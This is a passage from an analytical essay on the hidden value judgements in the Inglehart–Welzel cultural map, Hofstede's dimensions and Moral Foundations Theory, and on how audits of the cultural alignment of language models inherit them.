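They did this for 393,536 survey responses, averaged the coordinates within each country and survey year, and then averaged each country's yearly results. They excluded five countries, including Egypt and Qatar, that had no valid answers to at least one question, which left 107 countries.

Inglehart and Welzel averaged the answers within each country, then analysed the national means. Because the formulas are linear, this order affects the results only by changing the weights. The weights come from the correlations between answers, which are stronger between national averages because averaging cancels out individual quirks. The two axes account for 71% of the variation between countries on the ten questions but only 39% of the variation between individuals, so the map leaves out most of the differences between people even on these questions.

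Suppose two countries give the same average answers to nine questions and differ only on homosexuality, which respondents rate from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Country A averages 2 and Country B averages 8. If the standard deviation is 3, B is two standard deviations higher. Let the question have a weight of 0.3 on the horizontal component and 0.1 on the vertical one. (These weights are invented, but rotation rarely reduces the smaller one to exactly zero.) The differences between the two countries are then

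Δx = 1.81 × 0.3 × 2 ≈ 1.09

Δy = 1.61 × 0.1 × 2 ≈ 0.32

The constants 0.38 and −0.01 cancel because they shift every country equally. A single question moves B more than one unit to the right. For comparison, Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

Now suppose that happiness also has a horizontal weight of 0.3. If B's people were two standard deviations less happy, B would move back to A's horizontal position. An unhappy country that accepts homosexuality and a happy one that condemns it can therefore have the same x. The weights determine how much happiness offsets a given difference in acceptance. This trade-off is derived from correlations and doesn't measure what happiness or acceptance is worth, but anyone who treats a higher x as better accepts the trade-off.

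### What the mathematics leaves open

Principal component analysis doesn't determine which end of an axis is positive. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves the variance unchanged, since Var(−PC1) = Var(PC1), so researchers have to choose. Inglehart and Welzel made "secular-rational" and "self-expression" the positive poles, but the tables in their book present the survival/self-expression axis in the opposite direction, listing what survival values emphasise.

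Researchers also choose the angle of the axes. Before the final rescaling, rotating both axes by the same angle changes neither the distances between countries nor the share of the variation the axes account for together. Rotating them by 45 degrees would give one axis running from the traditional and survival corner to the secular and self-expression corner. Agner Fog compared many such maps in 2020 and found that the strongest dimension before rotation runs roughly along this diagonal. Inglehart and Welzel expected two dimensions based on their theory, one for industrialisation and one for what follows it, and the varimax solution fits this expectation. They report similar results from a rotation that allows the axes to correlate.

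Researchers also have to name the axes themselves, because a statistical program can't. In 1997, Inglehart called the right-hand end, now called "self-expression", "well-being". Inglehart and Oyserman's *Individualism, Autonomy and Self-Expression* compared national scores for self-expression, Hofstede's individualism and Schwartz's autonomy. The three correlated at between .62 and .70, and a single factor accounted for 78% of their variation, so Inglehart and Oyserman concluded that all three measure much the same thing. Yet the names suggest different judgments, especially at the other end, where Schwartz's "embedded" sounds kinder than "survival".

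Inglehart and Welzel have evidence for their labels. People in countries at the survival end tend to be dissatisfied with their household's finances (a correlation of .83 with the axis) and to put a good income and a safe job ahead of a sense of accomplishment (.74). They are also more likely to think that men make better political leaders than women (.86), which fits a contrast with emancipation. But they are also more likely to want more emphasis on developing technology (.78), to want the government to do more to provide for everyone (.68), and to expect scientific discoveries to help humanity (.60). A researcher who began with those last three correlates might have called the survival end "progress and solidarity". The correlations alone don't rule out that name, though it would be a worse one because it ignores the strongest correlates.

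Lundgren (2015) makes a similar point about question wording in *Knowledge production and the World Values Survey*. People in Western democracies often endorse the statement "I seek to be myself rather than to follow others", which the survey's researchers interpret as independence. Lundgren suggests that a person with the same attitude might equally have agreed with "I do not care much about what other people think".

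### Human development

The names come from a revised version of modernisation theory, the old idea that economic development changes a society's culture and politics in predictable ways. Inglehart and Welzel describe two stages. Industrialisation moves workers from farms to factories and shifts authority from religion to science and the state, which pushes a society up the map. This stage doesn't make people much freer, because assembly lines and mass parties depend on discipline. When services and knowledge work replace factory work, people gain more control over their daily lives and begin to question authority of any kind, which pushes the society to the right on the map.

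The theory's central claim is that people who grow up unsure of having enough to eat give priority to order, income and familiar rules, while people secure enough to take survival for granted are freer to care about self-expression. Because people acquire their basic values young, a society's values change mostly as one generation replaces another. As evidence, Inglehart and Welzel's introduction reports that younger people in rich countries place much more emphasis on secular-rational and self-expression values than older people do. In poor countries without sustained growth, the generations hardly differ. People also don't become more traditional as they age, as they would if the gap merely reflected stages of life.

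Inglehart and Welzel qualify their theory in ways that summaries of the map often omit. They describe the trend as probabilistic and reversible. In most of the former Soviet Union, people moved back towards survival values in the 1990s as their economies collapsed, although they were as well educated as before. Inglehart and Welzel also argue that religious and political history has lasting effects on values, so countries are not all converging on one culture. They deny that modernisation means becoming American, since the United States is far more religious and traditional than other rich countries. Rich oil exporters such as Bahrain are a harder case for the theory, because their people are secure but place much less emphasis on self-expression than people in postindustrial countries. Inglehart and Welzel's explanation is that security promotes self-expression only when combined with the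 experience of autonomy that comes from varied, skilled work. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a rich country that still emphasises survival values no longer counts against it.

The Inglehart–Welzel theory of human development combines socioeconomic development, self-expression values and democracy into a single process. Development gives people the means to act on their own choices, self-expression values lead them to prioritize doing so, and democracy gives them the right to. In data from 73 nations, a single factor accounted for 91% of the variation in measures of the three. In the proposed causal order, development changes people's values, and the new values then bring effective democracy.

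Inglehart and Welzel use openly evaluative language. They write that the process they describe creates "increasingly humanistic societies", while its reversal brings "retrogression toward authoritarian and xenophobic societies". Where conformism prevails, "people's minds tend to be closed". In the final chapter, they explain that their selection of variables "is guided by a normative standard", namely how much choice people have. An audit that uses the map can easily leave this standard out. Tao and colleagues introduce the map as "an established method", which is accurate but doesn't tell readers that Inglehart and Welzel also had a standard for judging societies.

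### The case for choice as the standard

Inglehart and Welzel knew that critics would call this standard Western. Their first defence is that the ability to act on deliberate choices most distinguishes humans from other animals, so a standard based on it can't be biased against any culture. This argument is weak because an ability can be unique to humans without being a good measure of a society's development. For example, only humans can take lifelong vows or design instruments of torture.

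Their second defence is that people everywhere want choice. They report that life satisfaction is higher in societies that offer more choice, in every cultural zone, and that people who feel they have little choice are less satisfied. This is better evidence, because it concerns what happens to people rather than what makes the species unusual. A researcher couldn't test the claim fairly with the map's horizontal axis, though, because a question about happiness is one of the five whose answers determine a country's position on it.

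Inglehart and Welzel also answer Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, who held that individual freedom is alien to Asian cultures. They think it is "arrogant and patronizing" to claim that only Westerners need or want choice, and they warn that governments use the claim to excuse repression. They cite Asian dissidents who wanted freedom of expression, and Christian fundamentalists in the West who think there is too much of it. They add that ten centuries ago Islamic societies allowed more religious, artistic and economic freedom than Christian ones did. Emancipation needn't be secular either, since in low-income countries such as Bangladesh and Nigeria, people with more emancipative values tend to be more religious, with correlations as high as .47.

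This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks only Westerners want freedom. But people can want freedom and still want other things more, and the book does less to show that a society with more choice is more developed overall than one with, say, stronger families. The authors compare their ranking with the United Nations' Human Development Reports and ask whether only Westerners prefer being rich to being poor, or educated to ignorant. Lundgren accepts such rankings for literacy or income but objects to treating some *values* as more developed than others. The difference matters because most people who can't read would like to, while parents who rank obedience above independence don't see their low position on the cultural map as a deficiency.

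Lundgren also doubts that the answers reveal values at all. She imagines two people who must wait outdoors for an hour and can have either a blanket or a book. One waits at 20 degrees below zero and takes the blanket, while the other waits at 20 above and takes the book. Their choices don't show that the second person cares more about intellectual stimulation. Similarly, people in an unstable country may endorse a strong leader because they fear civil war, and Swedes might do the same if they moved there.

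Inglehart could accept much of this, since he also thinks insecurity produces such answers. He and Lundgren disagree about whether the answers would change quickly if circumstances did. People who grew up in hard times kept different priorities through decades of prosperity, which supports Inglehart. But the post-Soviet reversal favours Lundgren, because it happened within a few years, too fast for one generation to have replaced another. Inglehart and Welzel allow for such short-term effects, so a country's position reflects both lasting values and present conditions.

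### Whether the scores mean the same everywhere

Much of the recent dispute concerns a successor to the horizontal axis, the emancipative values index, which Welzel published in 2013. It has twelve items in four groups:

- choice: whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable
- equality: women's access to jobs, political leadership and university
- autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination, and need not learn obedience
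- voice: priorities such as free speech and having a say at work and in the community

The index is a purer measure of values than the map's horizontal axis because it leaves out happiness, trust and petitions. It also includes abortion and children's obedience, which belong to the map's vertical axis. A criticism of the map therefore doesn't automatically apply to the index, or the reverse, though both rest on the same theory.

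Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested whether the index has measurement invariance, meaning that equal scores mean the same thing in different countries. He found that it lacks invariance both across countries and across larger cultural zones, and that it mixes several value dimensions that relate differently to political outcomes such as democracy. Researchers can validly compare only the "choice" items between countries, at least with a statistical method that tolerates small discrepancies.

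Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, had already rejected this kind of test. They argue that an index can correlate strongly with other facts about countries even if its items don't correlate among individuals, and that researchers should judge it mainly by those external correlations. The dispute depends partly on what kind of thing an index is. A thermometer reading reflects a temperature that exists independently of it, so several good thermometers should agree. A cost-of-living index is a total that its makers define, and it remains useful even if food prices and rents move separately. Welzel and Inglehart's argument works best if emancipative values resemble the cost of living. Sokolov uses thought experiments and data to argue that they are more like temperature.

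An index's correlations with outside variables show that it is useful for something, but not that it measures what its name suggests. It might predict democracy through only one of its parts, or because all its parts rise with wealth. The defence is even less help to someone scoring a chatbot, which has no level of democracy or national income for its score to predict.

In a 2012 exchange with Welzel in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Eduard Bomhoff and Mary Gu criticised the self-expression index itself. They accept that tolerance, trust and postmaterialism are rising in many countries and that it usually makes sense to combine them. They make an exception for East Asia, where people often hold conservative views about work and family but are trusting and postmaterialist. Elsewhere, people with these conservative views tend to be less trusting and more suspicious of democracy.

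In his reply, *The Myth of Asian Exceptionalism*, Welzel called Bomhoff and Gu's results inconclusive and argued that a proper analysis of the same survey supports the opposite conclusion, that education and emancipative values encourage democratic aspirations in Asia just as they do in the West. In their rejoinder, Bomhoff and Gu made the narrower point that in East Asia, accepting homosexuality correlates with the other components of the index in the opposite direction from the rest of the world, and that people there who don't accept it want democracy no less than those who do.

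These positions are partly compatible. Welzel may be right that emancipative values promote democracy in Asia, and Bomhoff and Gu may also be right that the index combines the wrong things there. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that trust and acceptance of homosexuality both have a weight of 0.3. If one East Asian society is a standard deviation higher than another on trust and a standard deviation lower on acceptance, the two differences cancel out, so the societies get the same x and the map shows neither difference.

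### Whether the values bring democracy

The theory's political claim is that self-expression values help to cause democracy. Inglehart and Welzel support it by comparing countries before and after the wave of democratisation that peaked around 1990. Countries where people placed more emphasis on self-expression beforehand tended to be more democratic afterwards, and this relationship was stronger than the one between earlier democracy and later self-expression values.

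Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen challenged the claim that self-expression values make a country more democratic in 2017. They compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries, such as religion or colonial history, could not distort the result. They found no robust evidence for the claim. Welzel, Inglehart and Kruse replied in *Pitfalls in the Study of Democratization* (2017).

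The 2005 book already contains a reason to distrust tests that rely on changes within countries. Inglehart and Welzel imagine that tolerance of homosexuality rises from 4% to 8% in Nigeria and from 76% to 78% in the Netherlands. Nigeria has changed more, but the Netherlands legalises same-sex marriage, because a large tolerant majority had built up there over fifty years. Outside forces can also delay the effect of such a majority. In Eastern Europe, demand for freedom had grown for decades before 1989, but it could have little effect until Soviet leaders stopped using troops to prop up communist governments. If they are right, a researcher who examines only recent changes will miss the cause. But comparing only levels makes it hard to separate the effect of values from the effects of all the other differences between the Netherlands and Nigeria. Both weaknesses are real, and a few decades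 of surveys may not be enough to settle the matter.

Welzel later argued in the *Journal of Democracy* that emancipative values are rising around the world and that this favours democracy in the long run. In the appendix to *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, Foa, Mounk and Klassen checked the trend in countries that were not full democracies in 1995. Across 29 of them, the average score on the emancipative values index, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.35 in the first survey and 0.36 in the latest. The average had risen in the established democracies.

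Critics say Welzel found a rising trend elsewhere because he estimated past values from present ones. His method treats every difference between old and young as a lasting difference between generations, then adds a further increase for each passing year. The critics say this would produce a long-term rise whatever the survey results. The method also implies that values became more liberal in Spain in the decade after Franco took power, and in Iran during the first decade of the Islamic Republic. Welzel's evidence for lasting generational differences came mainly from rich countries, so the method is less well supported in poor ones.

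The critics then tested the theory's predictions. The theory implies that a country should become more democratic if its people's values are more liberal than its institutions, and less democratic if they are less liberal. Of the 37 countries that should have become more democratic after 2013, seven had done so by 2020, and of the 40 that should have become less democratic, 13 had. These counts are approximate because the critics' lists contain errors, with Japan, Pakistan and the Philippines appearing under both predictions. But overall, the gap between values and institutions accounted for about 1% of the variation in later changes in democracy.

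They also built 20,000 alternative indices from other survey questions on the same four themes. Welzel's index correlated with democracy better than 99% of them in the data available when he published it, but worse than the average one in data collected after 2014. This suggests that Welzel, perhaps unconsciously, picked questions that happened to fit the democracies of the time. If his index had led because some of the alternatives, such as attitudes to adultery or soft drugs, are poorer measures of emancipation, it should have kept its lead in the new data.

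Defenders can fairly reply that seven years is a short time for a theory about generations, and that even the average alternative index correlated with democracy at .51. China is harder for the theory to explain. In 2005, Inglehart and Welzel expected it to become democratic eventually if its high growth continued. China then grew much richer, but its score on the index fell slightly, from 0.41 in its first survey to 0.39 in the latest, and it remains a one-party state. The prediction had no deadline, so it could still come true, but the theory implies that greater wealth should already have visibly changed China's values. The critics draw no conclusion about whether liberal values or democracy will spread.

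### Can someone accept the map and reverse the ranking?

Taylor's test, described earlier, is whether someone who rejects a framework's valuation can keep the framework. A bishop who believes that obedience to God matters more than choosing how to live could accept all the map's coordinates, agree that prosperity moves societies to the right on the map, and regret it. He might even agree that choice is good in itself. He would be overriding the theory's valuation without changing the theory.

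Undermining it takes more. Scott Flanagan and his colleagues fear that people with self-expression values will take part in community life only when it benefits them, and that democratic communities will decay as a result. Inglehart and Welzel reply with facts, including the growth of laws against discrimination and of opposition to human rights abuses, which they take as evidence that self-expression makes people more concerned for others. Taylor would expect them to argue over facts, because if Flanagan is right, self-expression values weaken democracy and the last step of the human development sequence is wrong.

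The coordinates themselves depend less on value judgments. Sweden's horizontal position is the same whether or not Flanagan is right. But critics can't simply reverse the ranking, because the horizontal axis includes happiness and trust. A conservative who admires strict sexual morality and thinks physical security should come first can't just call the left-hand end better, since people there are also less happy and less trusting. She would have to prefer the left on some questions and the right on others, which would require a different map. Bomhoff and Gu's evidence suggests that real societies show such a mix, because many East Asians combine trust with conservative family values.

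The vertical axis carries much less of a value judgment. Inglehart and Welzel write that secular-rational values are perfectly compatible with authoritarian government, and that fascist and communist regimes arose while those values were spreading. On this account, a country is not better for being higher on the map. Welzel has sometimes given the vertical axis more evaluative weight. Lundgren describes a 2006 presentation in which Welzel defined human development by both axes together and described societies in the bottom left corner as "chaining" individuals to "survival communities".

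An auditor who wants only the empirical part of the theory can find a precedent in *The theory of human development*. In that article, Welzel, Inglehart and Klingemann (2003) acknowledge a debate about whether development, emancipative values and democracy are desirable, but say it can hardly be denied that the three tend to go together. Someone who dislikes all three could accept that claim. They could not accept the abstract's description of the combination as a "syndrome of social progress", because "progress" implies improvement.

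## Hofstede's dimensions and the nation as the unit of culture

Unlike the cultural map, Hofstede's dimensions do not rest on a theory of progress. His scheme does not imply, for example, that countries progress from high power distance to low. Critics looking for its value judgments have therefore focused on the names of the dimensions, the questions used to measure them, and the decision to give each nation a single score.

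### From IBM questionnaires to country scores

IBM surveyed its staff around the world in two rounds between 1967 and 1973 and collected about 117,000 questionnaires. Hofstede, who worked for the company, noticed that answers to some of the questions showed stable differences between countries. For *Culture's Consequences* (1980), he averaged the answers within each of 40 countries and looked for patterns among the averages. He found four dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance.

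Long-term orientation came from an attempt to check for Western bias. The psychologist Michael Bond had found four similar dimensions in other data, and Hofstede (2019) recalls that the two men were pleased until they wondered whether the match only reflected "our similar Western researchers' minds". Bond, who was based in Hong Kong, then designed a new questionnaire with Chinese colleagues and had it given to students in more than twenty countries. Three of the resulting dimensions resembled Hofstede's, none resembled uncertainty avoidance, and one was new. Hofstede adopted the new dimension as long-term orientation, which his scheme had lacked because the IBM survey had no questions about thrift or persistence. He added indulgence in 2010, after Michael Minkov found it in the World Values Survey.

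The table lists the topics of the questions in the 2013 version of the Values Survey Module.

| Dimension | What a high score is supposed to mean | Topics of the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People accept unequal power | A boss one can respect; being consulted by the boss; fear of contradicting the boss; having two bosses |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their close family, not a larger group | Time for private life; job security; interesting work; a job that family and friends respect |
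| Masculinity | Achievement and success matter more than cooperation and quality of life | Recognition; pleasant colleagues; a desirable place to live; promotion |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations | Nervousness; state of health; whether managers need precise answers; whether rules may be broken |
| Long-term orientation | People give up present rewards for future ones | Service to friends; thrift; national pride; persistence |
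| Indulgence | Society lets people enjoy life freely | Time for fun; moderation; happiness; freedom to do what one wants |

For masculinity, respondents rate four features of an ideal job from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of little or no importance), and the general scoring formula given earlier becomes

MAS = 35(colleagues − recognition) + 35(place to live − promotion) + C.

Suppose that Country A averages 2.0 on all four questions. Country B averages 1.7 for recognition and promotion, meaning respondents there rate them as slightly more important, and 2.3 for colleagues and place to live. A's score is C, while B's is 35 × 0.6 + 35 × 0.6 + C, or 42 + C. Shifts of 0.3 on a five-point scale produce a gap of 42 on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. The researcher chooses C, so only the gap between countries is meaningful.

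Companies use the scores to train staff for work abroad, and management scholars combine them into measures of "cultural distance" between countries. Hofstede was both proud of the scheme's popularity and uneasy about it, writing in *Dimensions do not exist* (2002), a reply to one of his critics, "At times my supporters worry me more than my critics."

### Can IBM's staff stand for a nation?

The critic was Brendan McSweeney, an accounting scholar who had published *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* earlier in 2002. He pointed out that some countries' samples were very small, despite the large total number of questionnaires. Only six countries had more than 1,000 respondents, and 15 had fewer than 200. Pakistan's scores came from 37 employees in one round and 70 in the other.

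Larger samples of IBM employees would not have satisfied McSweeney, because his main objection was to a subtraction. Suppose that an employee's answers reflect the culture of the company (O), the occupation (J) and the nation (N), and that the three simply add up. If a researcher compares people in two countries who do the same job for the same company, only the nations remain:

(O + J + N₁) − (O + J + N₂) = N₁ − N₂

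But O and J cancel only if IBM's culture and each occupation's culture are the same in every country, and McSweeney saw no reason to believe that either is. Recruitment could also distort the comparison. For example, the populations of two countries might average 50 and 60 on ambition. If jobs at an American computer company are rare and prestigious in the first country, they might attract people 15 points more ambitious than average, while IBM's staff in the second country are typical. The IBM samples would then average 65 and 60, reversing the countries' order.

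Hofstede replied that IBM's staff did not need to be typical, because he was measuring differences between countries and any set of equivalent samples would do. He mainly objected that McSweeney had ignored the evidence from outside IBM. While teaching at a Swiss business school in the early 1970s, Hofstede had given some of the questions to 362 non-IBM managers from about 30 countries, and the major country differences reappeared. These managers all answered in English, so translation could not explain the differences. His 1980 book listed some 90 significant correlations between his scores and other national data, including surveys of representative samples, and by 2001 he counted more than 400.

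This is a good answer to the worry about recruitment. If the IBM samples had put countries in the wrong order, their scores should not have matched results from whole populations. But Hofstede conceded that replications usually confirm only most of the dimensions, and that "different replications confirm different dimensions". A dimension that appears among airline pilots but not among consumers may partly reflect the job, as McSweeney suspected.

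Later studies support some of Hofstede's dimensions better than others. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* used questions similar to his about work goals and stress, with over 50,000 respondents from nationally representative samples in 47 countries. Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity did not replicate, and answers to the questions meant to measure each one did not correlate consistently. Another survey, of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries, supported individualism as a robust dimension but suggested that power distance is only one aspect of it. An auditor who reports all six scores side by side wrongly implies that they are equally well supported.

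Hofstede also had a more philosophical reply. He used to write "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" for new students, and he thought dimensions didn't exist either. He argued that they are constructs, which researchers should keep only while they help to explain and predict behaviour. This answers the charge that he mistook his averages for real things inside people's heads. An audit of a chatbot can fail his standard, however, because a score that predicts how Danes behave at work need not predict anything about a language model.

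### The book in its own mirror

While McSweeney disputed Hofstede's measurements, Galit Ailon, of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined Hofstede's values. In *Mirror, mirror on the wall* (2008), she applied the value dimensions proposed in *Culture's Consequences* to the book itself, looking at how its wording devalues some groups and overvalues others. She concluded that the book has a normative viewpoint and a political subtext, and that interests had shaped the research as well as the prose. *The ecological fallacy in national culture research*, which surveys the main criticisms of Hofstede, summarises part of her case as a probable Western, male and managerial bias in the survey's design.

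All four power distance questions are about bosses, which makes that bias easy to see. Farmers designing a survey of unequal power might have asked about landlords, and daughters-in-law about mothers-in-law. People in a country could be relaxed with managers but deferential to elders, and the country's score would reflect only their attitude toward managers.

Ailon also suggests that dramatising tensions within the Euro-American elite obscures the greater inequality of power between that elite and everyone else. A 2011 letter by Hofstede, published in *Hofstede and Migliore*, illustrates this habit. He complained that American authors confuse individuals with societies, and explained that "Psychology is an American science, sociology a European science," a contrast that leaves out the rest of the world.

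Hofstede (2009), in *Who's the fairest of them all?*, answered Ailon in the same journal. He could strongly defend himself against any suggestion that he hid his values, because *Culture's Consequences* says that research into values cannot be value-free and describes his own values in an appendix. The Chinese questionnaire is even stronger evidence, because he and Bond looked for their own bias and changed the scheme when they found some. He could also object that the dimensions describe national societies, so scoring a book on them makes no more sense than scoring a person.

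That objection is fair against the mirror as a measuring device, but Ailon's argument doesn't depend on measurement. A reader can check for flattering and unflattering wording without giving the book a power distance score. Readers also can't learn from an appendix on the author's values how those values affected particular questions. Still, the commitments Hofstede did state become hidden only when someone reuses the country scores without the book's account of those commitments.

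In *Development and Modernity in Hofstede's Culture's Consequences*, Moulettes and Fougère (2007) read the second edition using postcolonial theory, the study of how colonial ways of thinking outlast colonies. They focus on Hofstede's language rather than the familiar objections to his methods. In their reading, he divides the world into a "developed and modern" side, made up mostly of Anglo-Germanic countries, and a "traditional and backward" side that contains everyone else. *Cross-cultural Management Discourse*, which describes a research project on the same subject, finds the problem in his comments on correlations, where he moves from survey results to discussing democracy, development and progress.

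Richer countries tend to score higher on individualism, but Hofstede insisted in his reply to McSweeney that such correlations don't establish causes. Wealth could lead to individualism, individualism could lead to wealth, or a third factor could explain both. Colonial rule is a plausible third factor, since it may have left some countries both poorer and more reliant on extended families. An author who writes at length about the correlation without discussing colonialism makes it easier to think that poor countries simply have the wrong culture.

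This criticism applies more to Hofstede's commentary than to his numbers, which don't all favour one side. He found that wealthy countries with low masculinity scores gave a larger share of their budgets to poorer countries, which makes the "feminine" end look better to anyone who values generosity. So the scheme has no single value slope like the one Taylor found in Lipset's theory. Each dimension can favour a different side, depending on which correlations an author discusses.

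### Masculinity under a new name

None of the four questions in the masculinity formula mentions men, women or gender. Hofstede chose the name because men and women at IBM gave consistently different answers on this dimension and on no other. Men put more weight on pay and advancement, and women on cooperation and good relations at work. But a difference between the average man and the average woman at one company is a weak basis for calling Japan masculine and Sweden feminine. *The absence of women's voices in Hofstede's Cultural Consequences* (Moulettes, 2007) argues that the dimension reproduces a prejudiced understanding of both gender and culture, and that the survey silenced women's voices.

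The Culture Factor's *Country comparison tool*, a website that displays the country scores, now calls the masculinity dimension "Motivation towards Achievement and Success". As with Messick's "flexible" and "rigid" labels, renaming the dimension doesn't change the scores if the questions, weights and respondents stay the same, so Country B is still 42 points above Country A. But telling a manager that her team is "too masculine" is a different criticism from telling her that it is too motivated to succeed, and the new name arguably flatters high-scoring countries as much as the old one stereotyped them.

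GLOBE, a large study of managers that built on Hofstede's work, split his masculinity dimension into assertiveness and gender egalitarianism. Hofstede (2006) objected that GLOBE had also kept some of his labels while changing what they meant. "Uncertainty avoidance" scores from the two studies can therefore come from different questions, and an auditor who mixes them up will compare a model with the wrong measure.

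Some AI audits replace the questionnaire with text that a language model has classified. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) uses the new name but defines the dimension by gender roles, gender equality and traditional gender values. It counts agreement with reducing the gender pay gap as evidence about the dimension. Such a statement could not affect a score in the four-question version. In this audit, the definition determines which statements count, so rewriting it could change the measurement as well as the label.

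### The nation as one culture

Hofstede knew that nations were a crude unit, but he defended using them because they are usually the only units available for comparison and "better than nothing". IBM's samples in individual Arab countries were too small, so, as Hofstede explained in 2013, he later combined them into one Arabic-speaking region, which ranked 7th of 53 countries and regions on power distance. Where that region's score is listed for a single country, it is an average across several countries.

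Even a perfectly measured national average says little about a particular citizen. Hofstede reported that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the total variance in his respondents' answers. Suppose the answers follow normal distributions, and take one country that is a standard deviation above the average country and another that is a standard deviation below. Measured in standard deviations of all the individual answers, their averages differ by 2√0.042 ≈ 0.41, while people within each country spread around their average by √0.958 ≈ 0.98. The chance that a random person from the higher country outscores a random person from the lower one is

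Φ(0.41 / (0.98 × √2)) ≈ 0.62,

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point. Someone who guessed from nationality alone would be wrong 38% of the time, even for two countries this far apart. The average can still matter for other purposes. A small shift in a whole population's opinion can decide a referendum.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for groups also holds for the individuals in them. It affects relationships between answers as well as single scores. In an imaginary example, three people in each of three countries rate their nervousness and then their attachment to rules from 1 to 9.

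| Country | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| C | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

Nervousness and attachment to rules are perfectly correlated across countries, but within every country, more nervous people are less attached to rules. A researcher with only the last column could reasonably combine the two answers into a national index of uncertainty avoidance, but would be wrong to conclude that an anxious citizen of B must be attached to rules.

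Hofstede built his dimensions from national averages, and he told Migliore that they are meaningless as descriptions of individuals. This is a problem for audits that apply the dimensions to language models, because nobody has shown that nervousness and rule-following go together across models as they do across countries.

The habit of treating countries as cultures extends well beyond Hofstede's scheme. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 benchmarks and sorted them by how they frame culture:

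- as knowledge, such as facts about foods and holidays
- as preference, meaning shared attitudes that surveys or annotators supply
- as dynamics, meaning something people perform in a particular situation
- as bias, meaning stereotypes that a model might repeat

Most prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference, and the value taxonomies treat it as preference. Anthropologists have long criticised that framing because it makes groups look more coherent and sharply bounded than they are, and leaves out internal disagreement, mixture and change. AlKhamissi and colleagues identify six recurring faults, including equating nation states with cultural boundaries, treating individual annotators as representatives of a culture, and favouring Western, urban people through the choice of platform. They recommend using realistic scenarios and having members of the communities concerned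 help design and check the tests.

The review covers 20 benchmarks chosen by hand for close reading, so it can't establish how common each fault is. At least one entry, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models, not a benchmark. But the review does identify a choice that auditors could often avoid, which is treating the nation as the unit of culture. In 1980 Hofstede could say that national averages were better than nothing, but an auditor today can download individual answers from the World Values Survey and compute separate baselines for regions, generations or religious groups.

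### What recent audits inherit

To avoid asking models artificial survey questions, Negru and colleagues collected 281 statements from Kialo, an online debate platform. They had four models judge which of Hofstede's dimensions each statement concerned and score, from −2 to +2, how strongly agreeing with it pointed to one end of the dimension. Human annotators checked a sample of 56 statements and confirmed 94.65% of the relevance judgments. They disagreed more about the scores, by an average of 1.2 points for individualism.

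The same four models, two American (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5), were then asked whether they agreed with each statement. On all six dimensions, the American models differed from the Chinese models in the same direction as Americans differ from Chinese people in Hofstede's data. For example, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree, and disagreement counted as greater acceptance of hierarchy. Switching the prompt between English and Chinese made little difference.

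Six matching directions out of six would be unlikely by chance if the dimensions were independent, but one statement can count towards several dimensions. The headline comparison also exaggerates the distance between the two groups because it used only statements on which they disagreed. If they had agreed on 95 statements out of 100, it would have compared them on the other five. With only two models per country, national culture is also hard to separate from the habits of four companies.

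The audit treats the nation as the unit of culture both in the human scores and in the idea that a model has a nationality. Negru and colleagues conclude that the models fail to adapt to their users' backgrounds. That would be a fault only if users wanted answers that fit their country's average, and an American who defends unpaid internships may not want such answers.

Other audits suggest that models have difficulty passing Hofstede's own test of usefulness. Negru and colleagues report that Masoud and colleagues gave models the standard questionnaire and found weak alignment that changed with the prompt and sampling settings. Kharchenko and colleagues asked models for advice across 36 country-language pairs. The models could tell opposing values apart but did not apply them consistently in their advice. An auditor has little reason to keep a model's score if it does not predict the model's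 advice.

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, use a different part of Hofstede's work, his "onion" model, which separates a culture's values from its everyday practices. They tested six models built for India and six global ones, using the cultural map, 94 opinion questions that Indians and Americans answer differently, and quizzes about customs. The Indian models were no closer to Indian answers than the global ones. An average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of the Indian models.

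Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that frameworks like Hofstede's treat nations as culturally homogeneous, but they consider them "useful scaffolds" for early work on alignment. That defence is reasonable for their main finding. A developer who advertises a model as culturally Indian should worry if Americans come closer to the national answers than the model does. The opinion questions also preserve more information than an average would, because they record what share of Indians chose each answer. But the shares don't show which Indians chose each one. A model far from the national pattern could still be close to the answers of young, English-speaking professionals in Bengaluru, and moving it towards that pattern might make it worse for them without making it much better for a farmer in Bihar.

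## Moral Foundations Theory and the counting of moral concerns

Researchers using Moral Foundations Theory give each person a separate score for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Unlike Hofstede's individualism scale, where a low-scoring country counts as collectivist, these scales have no opposite ends, so someone with a low score for loyalty simply seems to have little of it. This makes it tempting to count the foundations a person relies on and to treat a higher count as a fuller morality.

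### Five foundations and four claims

Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) recount in *Moral Foundations Theory* that Haidt and Joseph found their first foundations by reading theories of morality and values, a list of human universals and a study of other primates. They looked for concerns that appear across cultures and that evolution might explain. They compared these concerns to taste receptors, since the world's many cuisines all have to please tongues with the same five taste receptors.

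| Foundation | Problem our ancestors faced | What can trigger it today | Related virtues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Kindness |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Justice, trustworthiness |
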